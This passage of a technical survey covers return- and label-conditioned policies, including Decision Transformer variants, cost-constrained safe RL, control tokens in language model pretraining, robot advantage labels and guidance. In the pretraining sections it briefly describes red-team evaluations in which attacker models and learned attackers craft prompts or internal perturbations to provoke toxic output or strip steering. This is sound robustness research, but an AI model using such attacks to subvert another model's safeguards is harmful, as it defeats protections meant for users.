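Tanaka and colleagues attribute the mismatch between requested and achieved returns to the attention layers. In a Decision Transformer trained on Ant's medium-replay data, the first layer gave most of its attention to state tokens and very little to return tokens. This is weak evidence about the whole network because it covers one layer and one dataset. A token's influence also depends on the vector it contributes, so a token with a small attention weight can still have a large effect.

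Their modified network removes the returns from the main sequence and brings them back in two ways. First, after ordinary attention has connected the states and actions, a second attention layer looks only at returns. Its weights on the returns always sum to one, so states and actions can't crowd them out. Second, the return at each step rescales and shifts that step's state and action vectors:

s′ = (1 + γ) ⊗ norm(s) + β

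Here norm(s) is the standardised state vector, ⊗ multiplies entry by entry, and small networks calculate γ and β from the return. For example, if an entry of norm(s) is 0.5, one return might give γ = 1 and β = 0.2, which changes the entry to 1.2. Another return might give γ = −1 and the same β, which changes it to 0.2.

The rescaling reduces error more than the second attention layer does. On the medium-replay data, the full design's error was on average 32% of the Decision Transformer's. It was 41% with rescaling alone and 58% with the second attention layer alone.

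Steerability can improve with little gain in top score. On Walker's medium data, the error fell from 23.6 to 10.8, while the score at a high target rose only from 74.0 to 75.6. On Hopper's medium data, the error fell from 16.3 to 6.5 and the top score rose much more, from 67.6 to 93.7. Tanaka and colleagues took the Decision Transformer's top scores from earlier publications, so the comparison of top scores is less direct.

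The proposed applications also show why a small error between requested and achieved return isn't enough to establish that the target input is a goal slot. In one, the target return is meant to control the competence of game opponents, from beginner to expert, but a goal slot should leave competence unchanged. In another, an animated figure walks at low targets and runs at high ones. A slow walk can be as skilful as a run, but the error measure doesn't distinguish between doing less and doing worse.

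### Training the order of requests with a critic

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, change the training loss so that higher requests lead to better actions. Their method, Q-Align DT, uses a *critic*, which is a learned Q-function. During training, the program shifts all the return tokens in a recorded sequence by a random amount δ and compares the action predicted before the shift, a, with the action predicted after it, a^δ. If the request went up but the critic's estimate went down, or the reverse, the network pays a penalty of

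|Q(s, a^δ) − Q(s, a)|

This penalty is added to the usual prediction loss. Suppose the critic assigns the original action a value of 40. If a higher request produces an action worth 37, the penalty is 3. If it produces an action worth 40 or 55, there is no penalty. The penalty therefore discourages worse actions at higher requests, but it doesn't make the return match the request. A network that chose the same action at every target would incur no penalty, so it still has to learn from the prediction loss that a request for 55 should produce a return of about 55.

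The critic also learns from the policy. It estimates what follows an action using the next action the policy would choose if the request were raised by a fixed amount. With no increase, the critic mostly estimates the value of the recorded behaviour, while a large increase brings its estimates close to the value of the best behaviour the data support. In a test on HalfCheetah, larger increases generally improved the top score but slightly worsened the tracking of requests. Tracking also worsened with no increase, mainly at low targets.

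Yang and Zhang argue that the ordering helps because it rules out many policies. With ten targets and ten actions of different value in one state, there are 10 billion ways to assign an action to each target, but only 92,378 never choose a worse action for a higher target. They combine this with an error bound by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that grows with the fourth root of the logarithm of the number of policies. In this example, the logarithm halves, so the bound shrinks by only about 16%. The measured improvement is much larger, so the argument explains little of it.

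They measure steerability by the root mean squared error on D4RL's normalised scale, which gives large misses more weight than an average distance does. The table shows averages over the nine locomotion datasets, with top scores from the same paper.

| Method | Tracking error | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 | 76.2 |
| Return-Aligned version | 18.6 | – |
| QT | 34.2 | 89.8 |
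| QCS | 32.8 | 90.3 |
| Q-Align DT | 9.0 | 95.2 |

QT and QCS are earlier methods that also use a critic. Their top scores are about 14 points higher than the Decision Transformer's, but they follow requests much less closely. QT's loss shows why:

‖π(s, R) − a‖² − η Q(s, π(s, R))

The first term imitates the recorded action a. The second, weighted by η, favours actions with high estimated value at every requested return R, including low ones. A reader who compared only top scores would see QT as an improvement and miss the loss of control over the return.

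In Yang and Zhang's tests on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, the Return-Aligned version had an error of 50.2, compared with 30.9 for the Decision Transformer. Tanaka and colleagues had measured its error at only 1.8 on the same dataset. The range of targets probably explains most of the difference, since a network can follow targets closely within the recorded returns and still fail badly above them. Tanaka and colleagues stayed within that range, while Yang and Zhang varied their targets from the minimum to the maximum D4RL return for each environment, which seems to mean from a random policy's score of 0 to an expert's score of 100.

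The wide range also makes Q-Align DT's advantage harder to interpret. On HalfCheetah's medium data, plain cloning scores about 43. If the targets run from 0 to 100, an agent that always scored 43 would have an error of about 30, close to the Decision Transformer's 29.2. An agent that exactly met every request up to 43, and scored 43 whenever the target was higher, would still have an error of about 25. Q-Align DT reached 12.4, partly because its critic helped it score up to 65.3. The medium-expert data give clearer evidence of steerability, because they include expert behaviour. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, the error fell from 19.8 with the Decision Transformer to 1.2 with Q-Align DT.

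Q-Align DT also includes a small convolution layer that combines neighbouring inputs before attention. Removing it raised the average error from 9.1 to 12.8 but left the average top score at about 95. The new loss therefore isn't responsible for the whole gain in steerability.

In HalfCheetah, the reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort, and higher targets made the Q-Align DT agent run faster. Yang and Zhang used this to test the agent on a task that rewards running at a specified speed. They converted each speed into a target return by linear interpolation and didn't retrain the network. The agent's average return was −142.3, where values closer to zero are better, compared with −764.6 for the Decision Transformer and −121.6 for MACAW, a method trained on the speed task.

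This is evidence that a return input can serve an objective that the original reward didn't specify. It works because the recorded reward is closely related to speed. The user can't use the same input to request a backflip.

### Removing returns from the sequence

The Return-Aligned design worked fairly well when each step used only its own return. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that earlier return tokens are redundant because the only information they add to the latest one is the rewards already received. In the standard model of a partly observed environment, an agent estimates the hidden state from observations and actions, so past rewards don't help it decide what to do next.

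The transformer in the Decoupled Decision Transformer processes only observations and actions, which cuts its input from three tokens per step to two. The latest return is used only after the last transformer layer, where it rescales and shifts the output vector, so it can't affect any processing inside the transformer. A final layer then predicts the action from the modified vector.

Wang and colleagues also tested an ordinary Decision Transformer with all but the latest return token masked. The table shows average top scores on the nine locomotion datasets.

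| Network | Top score |
|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 75.0 |
| Decision Transformer, older returns masked | 75.3 |
| Decoupled Decision Transformer | 82.6 |

Masking the older returns made almost no difference, so their redundancy alone doesn't explain the gain. The way the latest return enters the network seems to matter more, although the shorter sequence may also help. Nearly half of the total gain comes from Hopper's medium data, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4.

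In the puzzle game 2048, all three networks scored 0.93, while Paster and colleagues, who used this task to test ESPER, had reported only 0.57 for return conditioning. The scores differ possibly because Wang and colleagues' networks always take the most probable action. In the simple gamble from the same work, with each action recorded equally often, this rule would pick the safe action every time.

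Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, tried more ways to feed in the return. Their SlimDT merges it with the state either before or after the transformer. On simulated robot-hand tasks, SlimDT averages 53.1 and the Decision Transformer 32.2. But the 53.1 average uses the best variant for each dataset, and the best single variant in their comparison averages 48.3. The locomotion scores are identical to those of the Decoupled Decision Transformer, so they aren't independent confirmation.

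The argument that past returns are redundant also holds less well for the robot-hand tasks. Rescaling by the return worked well for locomotion but not for these tasks, where a variant that used the whole sequence of returns did better. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* suggests that sudden changes in reward reveal important events that are hard to detect from states and actions alone.

Neither the SlimDT paper nor the Decoupled Decision Transformer paper tests whether behaviour follows the requested return. SlimDT's experiments, for example, use one fixed target for each task, such as 12,000 for HalfCheetah. The Decoupled Decision Transformer may follow the requested return more closely than the original Decision Transformer, but a higher score at one high target can't show this, and QT's results are a reason not to assume it.

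### What the history reveals

Past states and actions can indicate whose behaviour the network is continuing. Chen and colleagues found that removing this history had a large effect on Atari. Their shortened version received only the current step, including its return token and a stack of recent screens.

| Game | With history | Current step only |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 73.9 |
| Qbert | 15.1 | 13.6 |
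| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 0.6 |

The stacked screens already show movement, so in principle the current step should often be enough to choose an action. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that a longer history lets the network identify which policy produced the actions, and that this may improve learning. The experiment doesn't rule out other benefits of a longer input.

If the hypothesis is right, the history can counteract the effect of the requested return. In the earlier example of an expert and a beginner, a high target makes the expert eight times as likely as the beginner to be the one playing. If each of the last three actions is one the beginner takes twice as often as the expert, the two become equally likely. After two more such actions, the beginner is four times as likely. A network that predicts the recorded actions well should then mostly play like the beginner,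 even though the user is still asking for a high return.

During training, this inference is correct. At test time, the history consists of the agent's own actions, so an early mistake can make later mistakes more likely. The same mechanism could keep an agent playing well even after the user lowers the target. This might have contributed to the steady overshooting that Tanaka and colleagues saw with Ant, but they didn't test it. An experimenter could test this by giving the network histories from different players while keeping the current state and return token the same.

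The K = 1 results also show that the return token can't always replace the history. In Pong, the model with K = 1 still received the requested return but played barely better than chance.

### Inside a one-layer network

The effect of a return token is easier to trace in a very small network. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph Bloom trained Decision Transformers on a grid world with moving obstacles. The agent gets a positive reward for reaching a goal square, and the reward is smaller the longer it takes. It gets −1 for hitting a wall or an obstacle, and 0 if it survives to the end without reaching the goal. The training recordings came from a PPO agent as it learned, so they included good and bad play.

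Bloom analysed a network with one layer and two attention heads that saw only the current step, so it had no history that could reveal whose behaviour it was continuing. The achieved return formed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the requested return. The agent mostly failed at a target of −1, survived at 0 and reached the goal at high targets, but it was much less accurate in between. Bloom points out that targets between −1 and 0 never occurred in training and that low positive targets were rare. Low positive targets are also hard to hit exactly, because the agent must reach the goal after a particular delay while obstacles move at random.

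The target switched some behaviours on and off.

| Behaviour | Target −1 | Target 0 | Target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids obstacles | no | yes | yes |
| Avoids the goal | yes | yes | no |
| Avoids walls | yes | yes | yes |

At a target of −1, the agent stayed away from the goal and walked into obstacles. This looks more like aiming for a bad outcome than random incompetence. But it still avoided walls, even though hitting one would have earned the requested −1.

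The wall avoidance seems to come from the way Bloom encoded the grid. The program gave each type of object and each colour a number, and the network learned one weight for each. For the square directly ahead, the contribution to moving forward rather than turning right was

0.27 × object number − 0.742 × colour number

This gives −3.17 for a wall (object number 2, colour number 5) but only 0.14 for an obstacle (object number 6, colour number 2). The state therefore discourages walking into walls before the return token has any effect. Bloom concludes that this encoding is why the network avoids walls much more strongly than obstacles. So changing the target can change some behaviours while another stays almost fixed because of how the input happens to be encoded.

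To find which components produced each behaviour, Bloom replaced the output of one component at a time with its average. Without the first attention head, the agent entered the goal from above at a target of −1. Without the second, it hit obstacles at a target of 0.9. The layer after attention mattered for avoiding the goal when the agent approached from the left. Setting the outputs to zero gave similar results. Since different components handled different directions of approach, the network doesn't appear to have a single component that represents "avoid the goal".

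Bloom also proposed a mechanism for how the model avoids obstacles when the target return is positive. When the square ahead is empty, the second head attends to the return token, which pushes the model towards moving forward. When something is ahead, the head attends to the state instead, which removes that push and adds a signal against moving forward.

If this account is correct, giving little attention to the return token can be a useful part of the computation. This is another reason to be cautious about the attention weights that Tanaka and colleagues measured. Those weights are averaged over an episode, so they can't show whether a network ignores the return or uses it only in certain situations.

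Bloom describes the findings as a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence. The component tests rely on selected situations in one trained network, whose architecture Bloom simplified to make it easier to analyse. The behaviours fit a set of learned rules of the form "with this target and this object ahead, take this action". The analysis gives no evidence that the network searches over possible outcomes, though a one-layer network on a simple task may not need to.

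### Asking for a return and a safety cost

Some tasks record a safety cost separately from the reward, such as the number of collisions. The Constrained Decision Transformer receives a *cost-to-go* token as well as a return token. The user enters a desired return and a desired cost, and the program subtracts each reward and cost from the matching target as it occurs. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines when this works and proposes an improved version called RCDT.

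With unlimited data, the policy still multiplies the recorded agent's habits by a likelihood, now that of getting both the desired return and the desired cost. The error bound has the same form as the one by Brandfonbrener and colleagues and so grows with 1/α, where α is now the joint coverage of the two targets. Each target can be common in the data while the combination is almost absent. If 100 of 1,000 recordings have the desired return and 300 have the desired cost, but only 2 have both, then 1/α is 10 for the return alone and 500 for the two together.

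As printed, the inequality for cost limits only how far the achieved cost falls below the target, but safety requires a limit on how far it rises above the target. Applying the same argument to the cost avoided at each step, instead of the cost incurred, gives that limit.

A user who sets a safety budget of 20 normally wants a cost of at most 20, but the network learns from labels that mean "exactly 20". Asking for a high return with a low cost also doesn't make the network treat safety as the stricter requirement. If no recording achieved both, the network has no example to follow and may satisfy only one request or neither.

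The running update can make this worse. Costs are never negative, so no recording contains a negative cost-to-go. Once an agent exceeds its budget, the subtraction produces a negative token unless the program clips the value at zero. A negative token gives the network an input absent from its training data at a time when safe behaviour matters most.

The paper tests both methods on 34 tasks from DSRL, a benchmark for learning safe behaviour offline. The tasks include robot movement and simulated driving, and each is tested with three cost limits. In the table, a cost of 1 means the agent's average cost equalled the limit, and returns are scaled between the lowest and highest in the data.

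| Tasks | Constrained version, return | Constrained version, cost | RCDT, return | RCDT, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym | 0.55 | 1.09 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| MetaDrive | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The models exceeded the cost limit on many individual tasks, which the group averages don't show. The Constrained Decision Transformer exceeded it on 11 of the 34 tasks, and its cost reached 3.45 times the limit in one circle-driving task. RCDT exceeded the limit on five tasks.

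Even the results for single tasks don't show how well cost follows the request, because each one averages over the three limits. An agent that always incurred a cost of 30 would use 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 of its allowance at limits of 20, 40 and 80. Its average would be about 0.88, so it would count as safe despite exceeding the limit of 20 and ignoring the cost target.

RCDT changes training in three ways. It gives more weight to recordings with high returns and low costs, favours actions that a critic predicts will earn a high return, and penalises actions that a second critic predicts will have a high cost. The penalty increases whenever the policy's estimated cost exceeds a reference level chosen before training.

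These changes improve the average trade-off, but they also push the policy towards high return and low cost whatever targets the user enters. QT's similar push towards high value made its behaviour less responsive to the requested return. Showing that RCDT avoids this problem would require separate plots of achieved return and achieved cost as each target varies.

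## Quality labels in language models and robot policies

In larger models, the target input is usually a label for good or bad behaviour instead of a numerical return. A program computes the label from recorded behaviour, the network learns to predict the behaviour given the label, and the user supplies the label "good" at test time. The recordings normally contain many examples of both labels, so a user is unlikely to request something that no recording matches. Deciding what counts as good is the harder problem, and somebody has to do it before training.

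### Control tokens in a language model

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used such labels in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. They compare their method to the Decision Transformer. It has five steps:

1. Split each document into segments, which are sentences in ordinary text and lines in code.
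2. Score each segment with an automatic evaluator.
3. Put a control token in front of the segment: "good" if the score reaches a threshold and "bad" if it doesn't.
4. Train the network on the labelled text with the usual next-token loss.
5. At test time, start the text with the "good" token and let the network continue.

An invented match report shows the result of the first three steps. The evaluator here is a classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic (rude or disrespectful).

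| Sentence | Toxicity | Token in front |
|---|---|---|
| The match ended in a draw. | 0.001 | good |
| The referee is an idiot. | 0.95 | bad |
| The teams meet again in May. | 0.001 | good |

The network still learns to write the second sentence, but only after a "bad" token. By Bayes' rule, an ideal network would learn

P(segment | context, good) = P(segment | context) × P(good | segment) / P(good | context)

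Because the label comes from a threshold, P(good | segment) is always 1 or 0. If the next sentence has a 4% chance of being an insult, conditioning on the "good" token removes the insults and divides the probability of every other sentence by 0.96. In theory, this is the same as deleting the bad sentences from the training data, so any further benefit has to come from what the network learns by training on them.

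In training, every segment has its own token, so at test time the network could write a "bad" token halfway through a text that began with "good", and then continue with text to match. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes how the sampling program prevents this. For ordinary text, the program sets the probability of both control tokens to zero. For code, it blocks only the "bad" token, so the network can write "good" again before each new line.

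### What the labels achieved in 2023

Korbak and colleagues trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. They aimed for less toxic text, less personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that follows the standard style guide. The average toxicity score over 4,096 samples fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with control tokens. But the same classifier labelled the training data and graded the samples, so the test can't detect toxic text that the classifier misses.

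Filtering was a strong competitor, as it was for the Decision Transformer. It was best or second best at reducing unwanted text, and it beat control tokens on code style. But on personal information and code, it moved the model further from GPT-3, a much more capable model used as the reference for general ability. The comparison slightly disadvantages filtering, because Korbak and colleagues dropped whole documents with low average scores, including any good sentences in them, while the control tokens applied to single sentences.

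The models with control tokens did about as well as ordinary ones on language benchmarks. They did worse on programming problems, where filtering and two methods that weight the data by reward matched or beat them.

Korbak and colleagues tested robustness by having another language model write prompts meant to provoke bad output and refine them over ten rounds. After the last round, the models with control tokens still scored up to ten times better than ordinary models on toxicity and personal information, but their scores had worsened in every round and showed no sign of levelling off.

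Adding the labels earlier in training also helped. On personal information, the score was 0.0013 when the labels were present throughout, 0.0018 when they were added halfway, and 0.0023 when they were added for only the last tenth. Models that got the labels later also saw fewer labelled examples, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of timing and quantity.

### From two labels to several attributes

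Other methods use finer labels. *Quark* (2022) adds a set of reward tokens to a language model's vocabulary, puts one in front of each prompt, and uses them to reduce toxic and negative text. SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the single scale with several attributes, such as quality, helpfulness and humour. According to *HelpSteer* (2023), one model learns to predict these attributes from human ratings and then annotates a set of answers. A second model learns to produce each answer from the prompt and the answer's attribute values. In the HelpSteer experiments, the first model predicts nine attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 4.

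With several attributes, a user can ask for a helpful answer with little humour, which a good-or-bad label can't express. But nothing in the training checks that the answers have the requested values. *HelpSteer2* (2024) identifies this as a weakness of the original method and proposes a correction. The corrected version samples several answers y to a prompt x and trains the model towards the distribution that the attribute predictor implies:

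P(y | x, a) ∝ P(y | x) × P(a | x, y)

Here a is the requested set of attributes. This is the same product of habit and likelihood that a return-conditioned policy learns, except that the likelihood comes from an explicit evaluator.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its version of SteerLM drifted far from the model it started from and reached a very high perplexity, a sign of unnatural text. That version collects and labels answers differently from the original, so the result may not apply to SteerLM in general.

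### Labels in pretraining since 2025

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning tag into unsafe text, at random positions that make up 5% of the input. The tag never appears in safe text. At test time, a version of beam search avoids continuations that are likely to produce the tag. The label is therefore a prediction that guides a search, like the predicted return in the Trajectory Transformer, rather than an input the user supplies.

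*Introspective X Training* (2026) uses either five quality labels or written critiques. For the critiques, a language model describes high-quality output in the relevant field, and the trained model then receives this description as its condition. A user can therefore write the request in ordinary language instead of choosing from a fixed list.

The most detailed of these recent studies is by Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*. They start from a weakness of any label that sits in the same stream as the text. Suppose the training data mix two sources f, Wikipedia and Reddit. An ordinary model has to infer the source from the context:

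P(next token | context) = Σ_f P(next token | context, f) × P(f | context)

Whoever writes the context therefore controls the model's estimate of the source, and a few Reddit-like sentences can switch the style. Similarly, a Decision Transformer's history can outweigh its requested return. If f is a separate input, the second factor drops out.

Castillo and colleagues trained Mancelle-3B, a model of about 3 billion parameters, with such an input. Its labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can describe in words. The researchers merged related features and kept 844 units. For each stretch of training text, a program lists some units that are active in it and some that are not. A separate encoder processes this list, and the main network can read the encoder's output but can't change it. The researchers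 also spliced the training texts so that earlier text would predict later text less well, which makes the network rely more on the labels.

They then steered the model towards particular concepts and attacked it by adding text to the prompt meant to remove the concept. One attacker was a language model that rewrote its added text up to eight times, and the other was trained with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they fine-tuned Pythia, an open model of similar size, to take its steering request in the prompt.

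| Model and form of the request | Concept score kept after rewriting | Concepts removed by the learned attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle, fitted from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Mancelle, from a one-sentence description | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Pythia, instruction in the prompt | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia, SteerLM-style list in the prompt | 73% | 11 of 33 |

The gap was larger against attackers who could optimise the prompt's internal vectors directly. Mancelle kept at least 81% of its concept score, while the two Pythia versions kept 33% to 42%. The model with the separate input again resisted the attacks much better than one without it in a stricter comparison at about 400 million parameters, with the same data and training recipe.

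Part of the advantage over prompts may come from repetition, because the program supplies the control signal again for every stretch of text, while a prompt appears only once. The protection covers only the text input. Attacks that wrote directly into the internal layers weakened the steering about as much as they weakened other methods.

The separate input also has drawbacks. Before any attack, the Pythia version with an instruction in its prompt followed requests more strongly than Mancelle. Mancelle scored 35.0% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, against 38.6% for Pythia. Castillo and colleagues attribute such losses to repeating a small dataset nearly ten times, and they estimate that labelling enough text to train in a single pass would take about half as much computation as the pretraining.

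Mancelle's units describe what a text is about as well as how it is written, so they are closer to goal tokens than to the quality labels of 2023.

### How a value function labels robot actions

Robot policies take the instruction and the quality label as separate inputs. A *vision-language-action model* receives camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction in words, and outputs movements. The robotics company Physical Intelligence added a quality label to such a model in *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). The instruction might be "make me an espresso", and the label is the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative".

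The labels are based on human judgements of whether each recorded episode succeeded. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful episode and a large negative number at the end of a failed one. The return of a successful episode is therefore minus the number of steps it took. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the return from the images and the instruction.

A program then compares the predictions at the start and end of a short stretch of N steps:

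Aₜ = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

In this formula, o is what the robot observes, r is the reward, V is the predicted return, and n stands for N. Suppose the value function predicts 300 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 220. The advantage is −50 − 220 + 300 = 30, because the robot made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If the second prediction were 290, the advantage would be −40. The label is positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold, which Amin and colleagues set separately for each task.

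A single episode can thus contain both labels. If the robot drops a cup and then recovers well, the actions that dropped the cup get a negative label and the recovery gets a positive one. The return-to-go would be similar for both. The label also depends less on luck later in the episode, because the value function predicts an average. Luck within the short stretch still affects the label, so a clumsy movement that happens to work can get a positive one.

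The policy learns from all the recordings, good and bad, by minimising

−log π(a | o, ℓ) − α log π(a | I, o, ℓ)

where ℓ is the instruction, I is the label and α sets the balance between the two terms. In practice, Amin and colleagues leave the label out of some training examples at random, which teaches one network to act both with and without it. At test time, the label is positive.

The robots then practise the task. People judge the results, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. Amin and colleagues retrain the value function on all the data for the task, relabel the actions and retrain the policy. They start both networks from their pretrained versions in each round, which avoids gradual drift.

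### What improved on the robots

Amin and colleagues tested the method on two-armed robots. Throughput is the number of successful attempts per hour, so it reflects both speed and reliability.

| Task | Success requires | Effect of practice on throughput |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Folded and stacked within 200 seconds | Up 50% over two rounds |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | Folded and stacked within 500 seconds | More than doubled |
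| Double espresso | Served within 200 seconds without a critical mistake | More than doubled |
| Cardboard boxes | Built, labelled and stacked within 600 seconds | Fell after one round, doubled after two |

The failure rate roughly halved on varied laundry and espresso. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. The robots made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours.

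These gains combine the effects of the label, the new recordings and, on some tasks, human corrections. A comparison on T-shirts and shorts shows the label's contribution more clearly. Amin and colleagues used the same robot data to train policies with PPO and with advantage-weighted regression, which gives more weight to good actions instead of labelling them. Both policies had much lower throughput than the labelled policy. The weighted policy succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly. This is fairly strong evidence that the label helps on that task, though the competing methods might do better with a different implementation.

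### Who decides what "well" means

In this design, the instruction specifies the task, the label specifies how well to do it, and the value function defines "well". For π\*0.6, "well" means finishing soon and not failing. A user who wants the robot to fold slowly and gently can't get that from the label. The negative label stands for actions that made too little progress, including hesitation and mistakes, so it should produce poor folding rather than gentle folding.

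In one experiment, Amin and colleagues changed the definition of success. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt that started in a position from which the earlier policy often left the collar facing down, and an attempt counted as successful only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Getting this outcome required new judgements, a new value function, new labels and a retrained policy. No one could have requested it by changing the label at test time.

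Some labels don't come from the value function. Amin and colleagues mark all human corrections as positive, which they consider reasonable if experts always correct well. They also mark demonstrations as positive when fine-tuning on a task. The positive label on these recordings means only that a person performed the actions.

The evaluator can also be wrong. In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked labels against human annotations on two tasks, stacking bowls and hanging a key. On the bowl task, 98.1% of the positive labels produced in the style of π\*0.6 were correct, but only 71.1% of the good moments were labeled positive.

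Wang and colleagues think errors arise because the method subtracts two uncertain predictions and then applies a threshold, so a small error near the threshold flips the label. They instead train a classifier to predict the label directly from two moments. Its training examples come from ordinary demonstrations, in which a later frame normally shows more progress. On the bowl task, it found 79.2% of the good moments, with almost the same precision. It was also slightly better overall on the key task. For this classifier, "well" means local progress along the path of a normal demonstration, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge isn't an independent measure of how good an action is.

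### Making the label matter

A correct label is of little use if the policy barely responds to it. In π\*0.6, the label is a few words of text that pass through the language part of the network before reaching the part that produces movements. Wang and colleagues tested a more direct route, in which the label rescales the signals in every layer of the movement part. Tanaka and colleagues had made a similar change to the Decision Transformer.

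To measure the response, they give the policy the same observation with each label and compare the predicted movements. Their score is

B / (B + W)

where B measures the average shift that the label causes across many situations, and W measures how much the shift varies between situations. The score was higher with the direct route than with text, and methods with higher scores generally succeeded more often.

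The score would miss some useful responses, though. A good policy might need to move the arm left when the bowl is on the left and right when the bowl is on the right. If the positive label moved the arm left in half the situations and equally far right in the other half, the average shift and the score would both be zero.

With the new classifier and the direct route together, the robot stacked the bowls in 27 of 30 attempts (90.0%) and hung the key in 17 of 30 (56.7%). With the strongest earlier method that used quality labels, it stacked the bowls in 17 of 30 attempts (56.7%) and hung the key in 10 of 30 (33.3%). The difference in bowl stacking is hard to attribute to chance, but the difference in key hanging is less certain.

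### Exaggerating the effect of the label

*Guidance* strengthens a label's effect without retraining. It compares a network's predictions with and without the label, then shifts the prediction further in the direction of the difference. Image generators already used this technique when Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) worked out what it does to a policy in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*.

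They use networks that build an action gradually. The program starts with random numbers and takes many small steps, and at each step the network predicts a direction, v. With guidance, the program follows

v = v(no label) + w × (v(good) − v(no label))

where w is the guidance weight. At w = 0 the policy ignores the label, and at w = 1 it is the ordinary labelled policy. Suppose that for one joint the network predicts 0.2 without the label and 0.5 with it. At w = 3, the program uses 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1, which is further than the network predicts in either case.

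For an ideal network, the result is the policy

π(a | s) ∝ β(a | s) × P(good | s, a)^w

where β is again the behaviour policy. The recorded habits count once, but the likelihood counts w times. This corrects the main weakness of plain conditioning, as the earlier junction example shows. There, the recorded agent went left 90% of the time, although the desired return followed 5% of left turns and 40% of right turns.

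| Guidance weight | Policy goes left | Chance of the desired return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% |
| 1 | 53% | 21% |
| 2 | 12% | 36% |
| 3 | 2% | 39% |

The last figure is close to the planner's 40%. Guidance also reduces unnecessary gambling. In the choice between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that gives the same reward half the time, a weight of 3 cuts the share of gambles from a third to a ninth. Guidance can't help when only the gamble ever produced the requested return.

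Frans and colleagues prove that the guided policy is at least as good as the recorded one for any weight w, as long as the label's likelihood never falls as the advantage rises. The conservative update that Russo analysed is the case w = 1 with success as the label. The proof assumes exact advantages and exact sampling. It doesn't cover requests for an exact return, because their likelihood can fall as the advantage rises.

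In their experiments with rewards, Frans and colleagues call an action "good" if its advantage is at least zero, so its likelihood of being good is either 1 or 0. Raising 1 or 0 to a positive power doesn't change it, so the ideal policy is the same at every positive weight. They point this out, but found that changing the weight still improved performance. The improvement must then come from how real networks depart from the ideal, which the theorem doesn't describe.

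They compared guidance with four other ways of turning the same value function into a policy, on 17 simulated tasks. Guidance had or tied for the highest average score on 13 tasks, although they ran only four training runs per task and the results often varied widely between runs. They tried several weights for guidance and several settings for each other method. Trying another weight needs no retraining, so the search takes much less compute, but it still requires trials in the environment.

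Guidance also works when the input is a goal instead of a quality label. The program then compares the predictions of a goal-conditioned policy with those of a policy without a goal, and needs no value function. Eysenbach and colleagues had used the same comparison to correct relabelled imitation. On 24 goal-reaching tasks, a fixed weight of 3 raised the average success rate on 17 and lowered it on 3. Success rose from 4% to 30% in the largest point-maze task, and from 13% to 37% in a task where a robot arm uses camera images to move a cube. Many of the other changes were small.

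The guidance weight thus lets the user set how strongly the policy pursues a goal or a quality label. Performance usually rises with the weight until the policy moves too far from the recorded behaviour. Amin and colleagues warn that high weights can push a robot's movements to the extremes of their range and make it behave aggressively. They found it easier to get good results from a stricter threshold for the positive label, and they run π\*0.6 at a weight of 1 by default. Changing the threshold has a similar effect to changing the weight, but it requires relabelling the data and retraining the policy.

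## Whether an explicit target makes an agent safer

A target input might make an agent safer as well as easier to steer. The user can ask for a good result instead of the best possible one, and the agent imitates recorded behaviour that people can inspect beforehand. The support for this is mostly theoretical, and the closest experiments concern quantilization, a related method that limits how hard an agent optimises.

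### The case for imitating good behaviour

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (Marks, 2022) opens by comparing two ways of making a picture of a cat. A program that adjusts an image until a classifier is as certain as possible that it shows a cat produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. A generative model, which learns to produce examples that resemble its training data, makes a normal picture when given the caption "cat". Marks worries that an agent maximising a reward function would make the world as strange as that jumble, and sees the Decision Transformer as the counterpart of the generative model given a caption.

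Marks expects three advantages when the recordings come from people. Offline training involves no trial and error, so the agent can't break anything while it learns. The recordings also reflect preferences that the reward leaves out. If nobody in them knocks over a vase, the agent is unlikely to do so, even if the reward has no penalty for it. Finally, an imitator is less likely to come up with new behaviour, including new ways of cheating. Marks only sketches these points and isn't very confident in them.

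A commenter on the post objects that imitation is unreliable outside the data. People keep away from vases, so the recordings don't show an agent what to do once it has drifted too close to one. Marks agrees that this is a problem, but points out that language and image models still produce fairly normal output when given nonsense, and takes this as weak evidence of safety.

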